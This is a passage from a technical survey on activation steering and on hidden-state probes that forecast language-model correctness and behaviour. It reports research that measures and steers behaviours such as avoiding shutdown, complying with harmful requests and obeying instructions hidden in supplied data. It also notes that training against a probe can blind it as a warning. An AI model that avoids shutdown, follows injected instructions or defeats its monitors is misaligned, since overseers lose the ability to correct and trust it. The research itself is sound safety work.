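Here $s_t$ is the alignment with the target at token $t$, $s_0$ is its usual level without steering, and $m_t$ is 1 if the gate steers and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\varphi$ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, and $c$ is the effect of one intervention. The proof gives some reassurance about stability but doesn't explain why good timing helps. Under this equation, the long-run average alignment is $s_0 + cp/(1-\varphi)$, where $p$ is the share of tokens steered, so a gate that steered the same share of tokens at random would do equally well on average. The advantage of good timing in real models must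 depend on something the equation leaves out. Perhaps an intervention has more effect on a token that is far from the target than on one that is nearly right.

### Learning the dose for several behaviours

Combining behaviours makes a fixed dose even harder to get right, because each vector changes the hidden state that the others act on. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train the gates to allow for this. They want a model to answer in a given language and also, for example, formally or without toxicity. For behaviour $a$ at layer $\ell$, the direction $d$ stays fixed and a small learned formula sets the dose:

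$$\alpha_\ell^{(a)} = w_\ell^{(a)} \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell^{(a)}, \qquad h_\ell \to h_\ell + \sum_a \alpha_\ell^{(a)} d_\ell^{(a)}$$

This comes to about 131,000 learned numbers per behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The method steers the whole hidden state at every layer, so it doesn't select a subnetwork.

Gates trained one at a time can interfere with each other. Suppose the formality gate sets the dose to half of the hidden state's first entry. That entry was usually 2 during training, so the dose was usually 1. If the vector for German adds 2 to that entry in an earlier layer, the formality dose doubles to 2, even though the need for formality hasn't changed. Joint training avoids this by keeping both interventions active while the gates learn from examples that show both behaviours.

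The team tested 126 language-behaviour pairs on nine models. They scored each response by the harmonic mean of its language and behaviour scores, which falls below the ordinary average when the two are unequal. A response with 90 for language and 30 for behaviour gets 45, whereas the ordinary average would be 60.

| Method | Average, nine languages | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doses | 49.6 | 26.5 | 70.6 |
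| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 | 74.2 | 81.8 |
| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

The fairest test of gating itself is the comparison between constant doses (49.6) and separately tuned gates (64.8), because the team tuned each behaviour alone in both cases. The further rise to 82.5 reflects training the gates on the combination of behaviours, which the team never did with the constant doses. The jointly trained gates also beat prompting, which scored 72.4.

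Gated steering also did less damage to the models' other abilities. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% when two behaviours were steered with joint gating, and 41.6% when two were steered at constant strength. A loss of almost seven points is still considerable for a change of language and tone.

Learned gates can also fail by learning to do nothing. Gurgurov and colleagues add a penalty that pulls every steering strength towards a constant that worked well in earlier tests, and performance drops substantially without it. This is probably because the training examples already show the desired behaviour. If the first few words of an answer are in German, for example, the model will continue in German unaided, so opening the gate does little to reduce the training loss. In actual use, the model has to produce those first German words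 itself.

### Missed and late interventions

Every gate trades missed problems against needless interventions. In the worked GAPS example, the boundary between "toxic" and "harmless" is a value of 1, with about 16% of harmless text above it and 16% of toxic text below. If only 5% of text is toxic and the boundary is adjusted for this, it moves to 2.47, where the gate opens on just 0.7% of harmless text but misses 68% of toxic text. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting the assumed frequency of toxic text for different uses, but they have not tested this.

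Missing one entry has little effect when hundreds of others can still open. A miss by the token-level gate is more serious because the gates multiply, so when $q(h)$ is zero the model gets no correction, regardless of its individual entries.

The Gaussian comparison can also open the gate by mistake. Suppose the harmless values in the example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. A value of −3 would then be extremely unlikely on either kind of text, but less so on toxic text, because that distribution is wider. The gate would open and push the entry further down, although it is already far on the harmless side. Such values should be rare, and the fixed gate can't exclude them because it is based on the entry's overall record.

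It is harder to fix a gate that reacts too late. A gate that responds to the current hidden state can't change tokens already generated, and a gate with a memory needs several tokens to detect a trend. CLABS starts each response with a running average of zero, so its memory doesn't help at the first output token, which often determines whether the model refuses. The memory is also slow to clear. In the earlier example, after four tokens that each fell short by 2, a fifth token on target would still have a 51% chance of being steered, compared with 20% if the whole response had been on target.

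Eshraghi and colleagues note that some systems regenerate the offending passage, but this requires computing the same stretch of text twice. The alternative is to use a forecast to open the gate before the unwanted text appears, which requires a signal that is reliable that early.

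## Forecasting whether an answer will be correct before it is written

Researchers have studied correctness more than any other property they might forecast. On trivia questions, a probe that reads a model after the question and before the first output token can reach an AUROC of about 0.8. Much of that performance comes from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones, which helps an operator choose a model for each question but doesn't reveal whether a particular attempt is going wrong. Two researchers compared repeated attempts at the same question and found little or no early signal in mathematics and a moderate one on a set of logic puzzles. Nearly all these probes read whole hidden states rather than identified subnetworks.

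### After the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a very simple probe. They record the hidden state at the last token of each training question and average the states separately for questions the model answered rightly and wrongly. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{\left(h - \tfrac12(\mu_{\text{right}}+\mu_{\text{wrong}})\right)\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

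If the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then $w$ is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A question with hidden state (1.5, 3) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The 3 has no effect because both averages have the same second number.

They trained this probe on TriviaQA for six models and tested it on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a predictor whose only input was the question's text, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models.

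| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.708 | 0.583 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| Simple sums | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.835 | 0.449 |
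| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.573 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor did better than the probe in five of the six models. Someone with labelled examples of the questions a model will face may therefore not need its hidden states. On new kinds of factual question the probe nearly always did better, which is good evidence that hidden states contain something more general than a list of difficult topics. This looks like confidence, because questions a model answered with "I don't know" usually had even lower probe scores than questions it answered wrongly. Asking the model to state its confidence generally worked less well, but with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on simple sums it scored 0.913 and beat the probe.

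On GSM8K, the trivia probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60 in all six models, so it failed to transfer from trivia to mathematics. Probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on new questions from the same dataset, so this failure does not show that the models lack a signal for mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems and could predict success on them. The difficulty that their probes recovered was specific to each model and differed systematically from human ratings.

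These probes need little training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a usable direction with as few as 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. The signal is weak in early layers and levels off around the middle of the network. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also found intermediate layers among the most informative, so an operator could run the probe before the model finishes processing the prompt.

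Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely token, so each question had only one possible answer. When a model samples its answers at random, a reading taken before the answer is written can predict at most the model's success rate on that question.

### At the first output token

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state one step later, at the first token of the answer. (They are a different team from the one that applied ICA to language models.) They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the hidden state at one layer. Its accuracy on TriviaQA is often summarised as about 75%, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right. The table compares the classifier at its best layer with always guessing the more common outcome and with asking the model for its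 confidence after it has answered.

| Model | Commoner outcome | Asking the model | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 74.9% |

The gain over guessing ranges from 5 points in Gemma to more than 21 in the larger Qwen. In Llama 3, asking the model whether its answer was correct worked better, but that requires a finished answer. For short trivia answers, the first output token can be the start of the answer, so a reading taken there is partly detection rather than forecasting.

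Reading a model's hidden state before it writes an answer can predict correctness better than reading it near the answer's end. Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained small neural networks on the last layer's hidden state, either at the end of the prompt or just before the final token of the answer. On TriviaQA, the early reading gave AUROCs of 0.826, 0.839 and 0.820 in their three models, and the late one gave 0.767, 0.815 and 0.803. The final token may only be punctuation, so a reading on the words that carry the fact, where the H-neuron detector works, could still be better.

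### During the reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a probe has more hidden states to use and an early forecast could save more computation. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave 1,500 problems from the MATH collection, half easy and half hard, to Qwen3-8B. He trained a separate probe for each of ten points between 4 and 512 tokens into the response, using the last layer's hidden states at the four most recent tokens.

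The AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens and stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first hundred. A baseline that combined the length of the text so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token scored much lower throughout, with 0.59 at eight tokens. Later readings had a lower AUROC. David attributes this to a change in the sample, since easy problems finish early and only 566 of the 1,500 responses were still running at 512 tokens.

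Four tokens are too few for any mathematics, so the probe may have been detecting how difficult the problem was. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, predicting correctness only from which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of 0.77. At four tokens, the probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, but difficulty could still contribute to these scores because it varies within each half.

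David also limited responses to 512 tokens. A correct solution that needed more space would presumably have counted as wrong, so forecasting correctness partly meant forecasting whether the solution would be short enough to fit. In a later experiment on GSM8K with a different model, doubling the limit from 224 to 448 tokens raised the share of answers marked correct from 60.6% to about 94%.

### Hard questions and failing attempts

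Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why results like David's can't distinguish a hard question from a failing attempt. AUROC compares pairs, each consisting of a right and a wrong attempt. Some pairs come from the same problem and others from different problems, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

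Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and gets nine right on the easy one and two right on the hard one. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. Of the 99 pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, it ranks 72 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and the other 25 are ties that count as half. Its AUROC is 84.5/99 = 0.85, although it uses no information from the attempts themselves. With only one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, $\lambda$ is zero and the overall AUROC includes no within-problem comparisons.

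The same effect appears in real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was correct, using the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. In 92% of cases there was only one other attempt. The predictor used neither the hidden states nor the text, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in published work on probes.

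Bulut then rebuilt David's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and a public set of 128 MATH problems with 256 attempts each. The probe scored 0.849 across problems after four tokens, close to David's 0.84. Within problems, the same probe scored 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527) and stayed at chance at all ten points up to 512 tokens. The within-problem test used the 22 problems with a good mix of right and wrong attempts, which contain 94% of all failures.

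The rebuilt probe's score across problems also fell to 0.586 at 16 tokens, while David's stayed near 0.8 for much longer. Bulut attributes the drop to the last token's hidden state, which reflects the prompt at first but does so less as the model writes. But this does not explain why David's signal lasted. One reason could be that David set a limit of 512 tokens, while Bulut's data allowed 32,000.

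A probe trained mainly on differences between problems might miss a weaker difference between attempts at the same problem. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what was left. Its AUROC was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32 and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Separate probes for individual problems did well from the start on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning.

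These experiments covered only the last layer's hidden states, which Bulut recomputed with a compressed copy of the model, so another layer might contain more signal. But the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a strong signal in the states that David's method uses. A separate test on two newer small models is less informative. Adding 15 statistics from the first 512 tokens to a difficulty baseline raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167.

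Properties of a question other than its difficulty can also mislead a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that mix easy older facts with events after the model's training ended. A probe can do well on these tests by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure older facts that the model also gets wrong, and to measure only how much the probe outperforms a predictor that uses the question's year, subject, length and keywords.

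### Forty-eight tokens into a logic puzzle

The most carefully controlled positive result comes from Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model is given puzzles with a few facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A probe reads hidden states from three layers on all four passes, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response. It compresses these 24,576 values before the final classifier, so it draws on far more of the model than a small subnetwork.

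In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read each response up to the line that gives the final answer. Kirin checked 1,557 such responses and found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. The new version therefore excludes any response that states an answer within the part the probe reads. Kirin wrote the rules for recognising a stated answer before generating the data. Without knowing which responses were correct, Kirin then set the cutoff at 48 tokens, the longest at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer.

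On 412 held-out responses, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, meaning the average and lowest log-probabilities of the tokens the model had written, scored 0.515. The probe kept its lead in two further checks. The first removed 15 responses whose answer format the exclusion rules had missed, which slightly increased the lead. The second labeled responses by the model's first answer instead of its last, because the model often kept writing after it had answered. The probe then scored 0.777 and token confidence 0.523.

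But token confidence is a weak baseline. Kirin also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text-classification language model, to predict correctness from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. It scored 0.770, too close to the probe's 0.758 to call either better. DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 with the first-answer labels, so the comparison is fragile with so few wrong answers. On a second, larger set of puzzles, the two again scored similarly (0.701 for DeBERTa, 0.683 for the probe). A monitor that reads only the visible text may therefore do as well as one with access to the hidden states, though it requires running another model.

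Even cruder baselines can beat a probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a length-based rule scored 0.48 on held-out problems, while probes scored between 0.30 and 0.36 and did not beat the rule in any run.

Difficulty explains much of the logic result too. Prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. For the second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin therefore planned a tougher baseline in advance, which combined token confidence with six facts about the question. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval may include or exclude zero depending on how the software splits the questions for cross-validation.

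Because the model had answered every puzzle four times, Kirin could also hold difficulty fixed by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. In 73 held-out pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64 to 83%). The score therefore carries information about the individual attempt, but that information is also present in the text, since a simple classifier based on word and character counts reached 75%.

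The wrong attempts seem to differ from the right ones in how soon they give an answer. In 78% of all 237 such pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the response than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. Kirin noticed this after seeing the main result, but it fits the two problems in Bulut's data where failed attempts were unusually short. An early probe may be able to detect that a model is about to answer too soon, which is useful but much narrower than detecting that its reasoning has gone wrong.

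The signal has not yet appeared on another dataset or in another model. Kirin's probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% of 102 pairs on the same puzzles in a sibling model. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

### Selected neurons against whole hidden states

Few researchers have tested whether an identified part of a model can forecast correctness as well as the whole hidden state. Derogar Odolou and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ranked feed-forward neurons on one set of factual questions, then used the chosen neurons to predict hallucination on other sets. In both steps, they read the neurons' activations at the end of the prompt. The table compares the chosen neurons with the last layer's hidden state on TriviaQA, using the same number of inputs for both.

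| Model | Linear probe, neurons | Linear probe, hidden state | Small neural network, neurons | Small neural network, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.843 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.742 | 0.720 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.830 | 0.820 |

The neurons' slight advantage is over the last layer, which is rarely the best place to read a hidden state. When the team used the hidden state from the best layer and chose neurons only from that layer or earlier ones, the neurons led by 0.01 or less in each model with the neural network probe. Selecting neurons therefore doesn't hurt performance, and it makes the probe much smaller. With a linear probe, just 16 neurons did better on TriviaQA than the whole last-layer hidden state.

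Random sets of a few hundred neurons forecast correctness about as well as the neurons in a smaller probe, so the smaller probe isn't evidence that the forecast depends on those neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues also read their models at the end of the prompt, so their similar results count as forecasts.

Neither team compared its neurons with a predictor that sees only the question, which might do about as well. The text-only predictor of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues scored 0.846 on TriviaQA for a later version of the same Mistral model, about the same as the best neuron probe. This comparison is only rough because the papers differ in their questions and labelling.

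For sparse features, the closest evidence is the attribution-graph classifier that predicted faulty arithmetic steps one step ahead, but it was compared only with weak hidden-state probes. None of these papers compares a selected set of attention heads with a whole hidden state for predicting correctness in advance. A smaller probe may also have only a modest practical benefit, because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not measure any saving in time or memory.

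### Stopping and retrying

An operator might stop a response early because the answer is already settled or because it is likely to be wrong. Nearly all the measured savings come from stopping when the answer is settled, including the 500 to 900 tokens per query and the 35% of reasoning tokens mentioned in the introduction to this subject. Stopping for this reason doesn't require a probe. HALT-CoT, which David cites, stops when the model's probabilities concentrate on one answer. It saved 15 to 30% of tokens on GSM8K and kept accuracy within about 0.4 points.

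Abandoning an attempt that looks likely to fail is harder to justify, because something better has to replace it. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 20% of the time. If the probe responds to the problem's difficulty, it will flag nearly every attempt, and each retry will still succeed 20% of the time. Sending the problem to a stronger model makes more sense, and that is how Lugoloobi and colleagues cut costs by 70%. Retrying with the same model helps only if the probe can distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

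Kirin tested this on 180 harder puzzles. The model started six answers to each, a probe kept the two it rated highest after 80 tokens, and the same probe chose between them once they were finished. This gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% when the probe chose among three complete answers. The difference could easily be chance, with an interval from −2.2 to 12.2 points. The method also used more tokens per question (868 against 814), because the four abandoned attempts still used 80 tokens each. An early probe helps even less when several finished answers are available. Adding it to a baseline that already used the agreement among four finished answers, their length and their confidence did not measurably improve decisions about which to trust.

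Whether a fresh attempt is worthwhile also depends on why the model fails. Bulut had two small models restart problems from scratch with between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. With more tokens, the share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, so most of its failures came from running out of tokens. Gemma-4 stayed between 10% and 12%, so extra tokens barely helped it. In nine cases chosen because Ministral was making promising progress, continuing beat restarting every time at the same total number of tokens. These cases show what is lost by abandoning a good attempt, but not whether abandoning a poor one is worthwhile.

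### Qualities other than correctness

All these probes predict a label that someone can check against a known answer. They don't predict whether an explanation will be clear, a summary complete or advice useful, though these qualities matter in much of what people ask models to do.

A more general approach is to forecast the model's internal activity during the answer, then apply whatever probe is needed. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) do this for Qwen3.5-9B. They had the model answer 500,000 prompts four times each and averaged its hidden states over each answer. They trained auxiliary models to predict that average from the hidden states on the prompt. Some of these models predict a single vector, and others predict a distribution to reflect how much the answers vary.

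The distributions help identify which prompts produce varied answers. On new prompts from the same source, predicted and actual variation had a rank correlation of 0.83 for the best model. On a collection of prompts that elicit strange behaviour, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.63. The predicted variance was too large everywhere, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.

To test whether the forecasts are useful, He and Jiralerspong trained probes on real answers for four groups of behaviours, including self-harm and deception, and applied them to the predicted answers. One of the single-vector forecasts did better than a probe trained directly on the prompt in all four groups, although some gains were small. A language model supplied the behaviour labels, with little human checking. The researchers did not test clarity, completeness or correctness.

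The forecast is computed from the prompt alone, so it contains no information that the prompt's hidden states lack. Its advantage over a direct probe probably comes from the 500,000 training prompts, which needed no behaviour labels. The forecast gives every answer to a prompt the same score, so it can identify risky prompts but not which of their answers will be wrong. Hidden states from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answer activity of Gemma 4 12B almost as well as Gemma's own did, so much of what these forecasts capture must be a property of the prompt that different models represent similarly.

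## Forecasting behaviour in order to steer it

Knowing that an answer will be wrong doesn't tell you the right one. Behaviours such as refusing a request or flattering a user should be easier to correct, because the model could often have done the opposite. Kortukov and colleagues forecast six such behaviours sentence by sentence and used the forecasts to choose what the model wrote next. This moved every behaviour in the intended direction in all four models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) forecast whether an attempt at steering will succeed. A direction can be bad for steering a behaviour even if it predicts that behaviour well, and training a model against a fixed probe can make that probe useless as a warning. Nearly all the experiments below read or change whole hidden states, so they don't depend on finding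 a subnetwork.

### Measuring where a response is heading

To train a forecaster, Kortukov and colleagues needed to know how likely a behaviour was at points where the model hadn't yet shown it. They had each model write ten responses to a prompt and cut every response off after each sentence in turn. They sampled ten continuations from each of these points and counted how many ended in the behaviour. If seven of the ten complied with a harmful request, they labelled that point 0.7.

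Three of the behaviours come from multiple-choice questions about taking a smaller reward sooner, seeking wealth and avoiding shutdown. The others are complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in supplied data, and siding with a user whom Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23 to 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some of ten responses but not in others, so for those prompts the prompt alone doesn't determine what the model will do.

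A linear probe then predicted the label from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. For the accuracy of 64 to 91% given in the introduction, a forecast was considered correct if it and the label were both above or both below one half. Accuracy was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and the highest, 91%, was for compliance with harmful requests.

The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss chose the wealth-seeking option only 7.7% of the time, so always forecasting "no" would be right in roughly nine cases out of ten. The average error in the predicted probability is therefore more informative than the accuracy. This error was typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the three free-form behaviours and 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice ones. In every combination, it was smaller than the error from always predicting the average. Some of the error comes from the labels. Where the true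 probability is one half, a label based on ten continuations is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to be off by that much.

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish prediction features, which indicate what the model is likely to do later, from detection features, which respond to behaviour already in the text. They conclude that models represent the two differently, based on the experiment described in the introduction, where probes trained on final answers forecast poorly during the reasoning. They may be right, but those probes were trained on few undecided cases and no reasoning text. The probes could have failed because the inputs were unfamiliar, even if the model used the same direction throughout. A more direct test would be to remove the detection direction from the hidden states and see whether a new probe can still forecast the behaviour. Under either explanation,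 a forecasting probe should be trained on the points in the response where it will be used.

### Choosing the next sentence

Their control method, Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), leaves the model's activations alone. It repeats four steps until the response is complete:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of each candidate and estimates the probability of the behaviour.
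3. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, or the highest if the aim is to encourage the behaviour.
4. It adds that sentence to the response and discards the rest.

Suppose the aim is to stop a model from siding with a user who was unkind to a friend, and the model generates three candidate sentences at each step. "The user was clearly hurt" scores 0.8, "I should consider both sides" scores 0.6, and "The friend had asked for privacy" scores 0.3. The algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring sentence and generates three continuations from it. These score 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1, so it keeps the third. The method can only choose among sentences the model generates. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being suitable, a set of ten will include at least one suitable sentence 65% of the time.

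The table shows how often two of the models showed each behaviour when FPCG discouraged it, without FPCG, and when FPCG encouraged it.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward sooner | 5% / 46% / 89% | 3% / 18% / 69% |
| Wealth seeking | 15% / 43% / 81% | 4% / 13% / 32% |
| Avoiding shutdown | 23% / 47% / 78% | 20% / 41% / 70% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29% / 70% / 90% | 32% / 52% / 66% |
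| Obeying hidden instructions | 28% / 62% / 82% | 78% / 86% / 93% |
| Siding with the user | 14% / 70% / 94% | 40% / 66% / 88% |

The FPCG probe must be able to distinguish between continuations of the same response, not just recognise hard questions. Otherwise, choosing between continuations would achieve nothing.

Some of the control may still come from detection. The probe also scores sentences in the final answer. On a multiple-choice question, the candidates might include both "Answer: (A)" and "Answer: (B)", and picking the desired letter requires no forecast. Switching off the selection once the reasoning ends would show how much the earlier choices contribute.

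### Strength, quality and cost

To compare FPCG with activation steering, Kortukov and colleagues built ordinary steering vectors from the final answers and added them at every generated token. They used the strongest setting that made fewer than 10% of additional responses unusable (no answer could be extracted). In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, FPCG was stronger on three behaviours, about equal on wealth seeking, and slightly weaker on harmful compliance and siding with the user. Activation steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 tests, while FPCG raised it in one.

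Results were more mixed in the larger models. In gpt-oss, activation steering was stronger than FPCG on three behaviours but ruined almost every response on the other three, where FPCG still worked. In QwQ, activation steering was usually stronger. However, the smallest steering vector tested was already about half as long as a typical hidden state, so a smaller one might have worked in some of the cases where the output broke down.

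FPCG's text stays fluent because the model writes every sentence without interference. The claim that it loses almost no quality is slightly overstated, though. In nearly all the tests, at most 3% of responses were unusable, but the figure reached 15% when FPCG steered the DeepSeek model towards siding with users and 18% when it steered gpt-oss towards seeking wealth.

FPCG also differs from the method it is compared with in both its probe and how it acts on that probe. Its advantage may therefore come from choosing among natural sentences and have little to do with prediction features. Running FPCG with a detection probe would separate the two effects.

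FPCG generates ten candidates for each sentence, so it produces roughly ten times as much text. The running times differ less, perhaps because a GPU can generate candidates in parallel. On the DeepSeek model, one FPCG experiment took 2 to 32 hours on a single GPU, compared with 2 to 20 hours for activation steering. Labelling the training data took another 6 to 24 hours per behaviour. Generating two candidates instead of ten still produced a significant effect, and would take much less compute.

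### Forecasting whether steering will work

Activation steering takes far less computation per response, but someone has to find a suitable strength. To study this, Fan and colleagues built ASTEER, a collection of 1.42 million steered responses covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The concepts range from surface features, such as emojis, to personas, such as a sceptical reviewer. The team steered with mean differences at 45 strengths and with the weights of trained probes at 18 strengths.

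GPT-5-nano labelled each response as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer answers the prompt coherently). Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600. Averaged over all strengths, only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded. Surface features were the hardest to steer. Steering with mean differences in Gemma-2-2B succeeded 12% of the time for surface features, 30% for features of tone and argument, and 27% for personas and topics.

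The team's classifier, SteerBoost, reads only the beginning of a steered response. The model generates up to six tokens with steering, then processes the same tokens without it. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of hidden states comes from the intervention. At the steered layer, that difference is exactly the added vector. In later layers, it also reflects how the model has processed that vector. Suppose the steering direction is (1, 0), and a later hidden state is (2, 2) without steering and (3, 3) with it. The difference is (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and a cosine of 0.71 with the steering direction, so part of the change is now in a different direction.

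SteerBoost computes such lengths and cosines at four token positions and seven layers, along with how they change from token to token. Gradient-boosted decision trees then predict one of the three outcomes. Fan and colleagues evaluate the predictions with macro-F1. For each outcome, precision $P$ is the share of its predictions that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of its actual cases that the classifier finds. The score for that outcome is

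$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the outcomes. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are too weak, 20 successful and 30 too strong. A classifier that always predicts "too weak" has an F1 of 0.67 for that outcome and zero for the others, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22, although it is right half the time.

SteerBoost scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on concepts absent from its training data. The table shows what each kind of information contributed when the team steered with mean differences. Each entry is the range over the three models.

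| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1, familiar concepts | Macro-F1, new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength and vector length only | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Lengths and cosines only | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Everything | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.72 |

For familiar concepts, much of the forecast's accuracy comes from two numbers that can be calculated before running the model. The hidden states contribute more for new concepts, where forecasting is more useful. The classifier recognised 87 to 93% of over-steered responses, but it mistook 20 to 37% of successfully steered responses for under-steered ones.

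Some of these forecasts partly detect what has already happened, since six tokens can be enough to show that a response is in capitals or has turned into gibberish. A classifier that read only the text of those tokens would be a useful comparison, but Fan and colleagues compared SteerBoost only with probes on single hidden states. Those probes did about as well as SteerBoost on familiar concepts if someone picked the best layer and token, but lost 9 to 13 points on new ones.

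To find a good strength for a given prompt and concept, SteerBoost ranks all the strengths by their predicted chance of success. The model then writes full responses in that order until the judge approves one. With up to 20 attempts, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A simpler search that starts with the lowest strength and stops at the first success needed about two and a half times as many tokens as SteerBoost. SteerBoost still relies on a judge to check each attempt, and its first choice of strength isn't reliably right.

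### Reading a decision before the first token

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, predicted and steered whether Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most in this field, answers a request or asks a clarifying question. The model received 100 requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 in substance and asked a clarifying question about the other 42.

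A probe on the last prompt token predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had written none of these responses, scored 0.72. Much of the signal must therefore be about the prompt, probably how ambiguous it is. The gap between the two scores may reflect the larger model's own decision, or only that it understands the request better.

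Jalal-Kamali then computed the mean difference between the two groups on half the prompts and added it at layer 40, at seven strengths, while the model answered the other half. From the most negative strength to the most positive, the rate of clarifying questions was 0, 4, 16, 40 (at zero strength), 50, 60 and 86%. The text stayed fluent even at both extremes, where the added vector was about as long as a typical hidden state.

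Removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. With $\hat v$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the operation at every layer is

$$h \to h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Removing the direction lowered the number of clarifying questions in 50 responses from 21 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the prompts were swapped. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 questions. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prompts.

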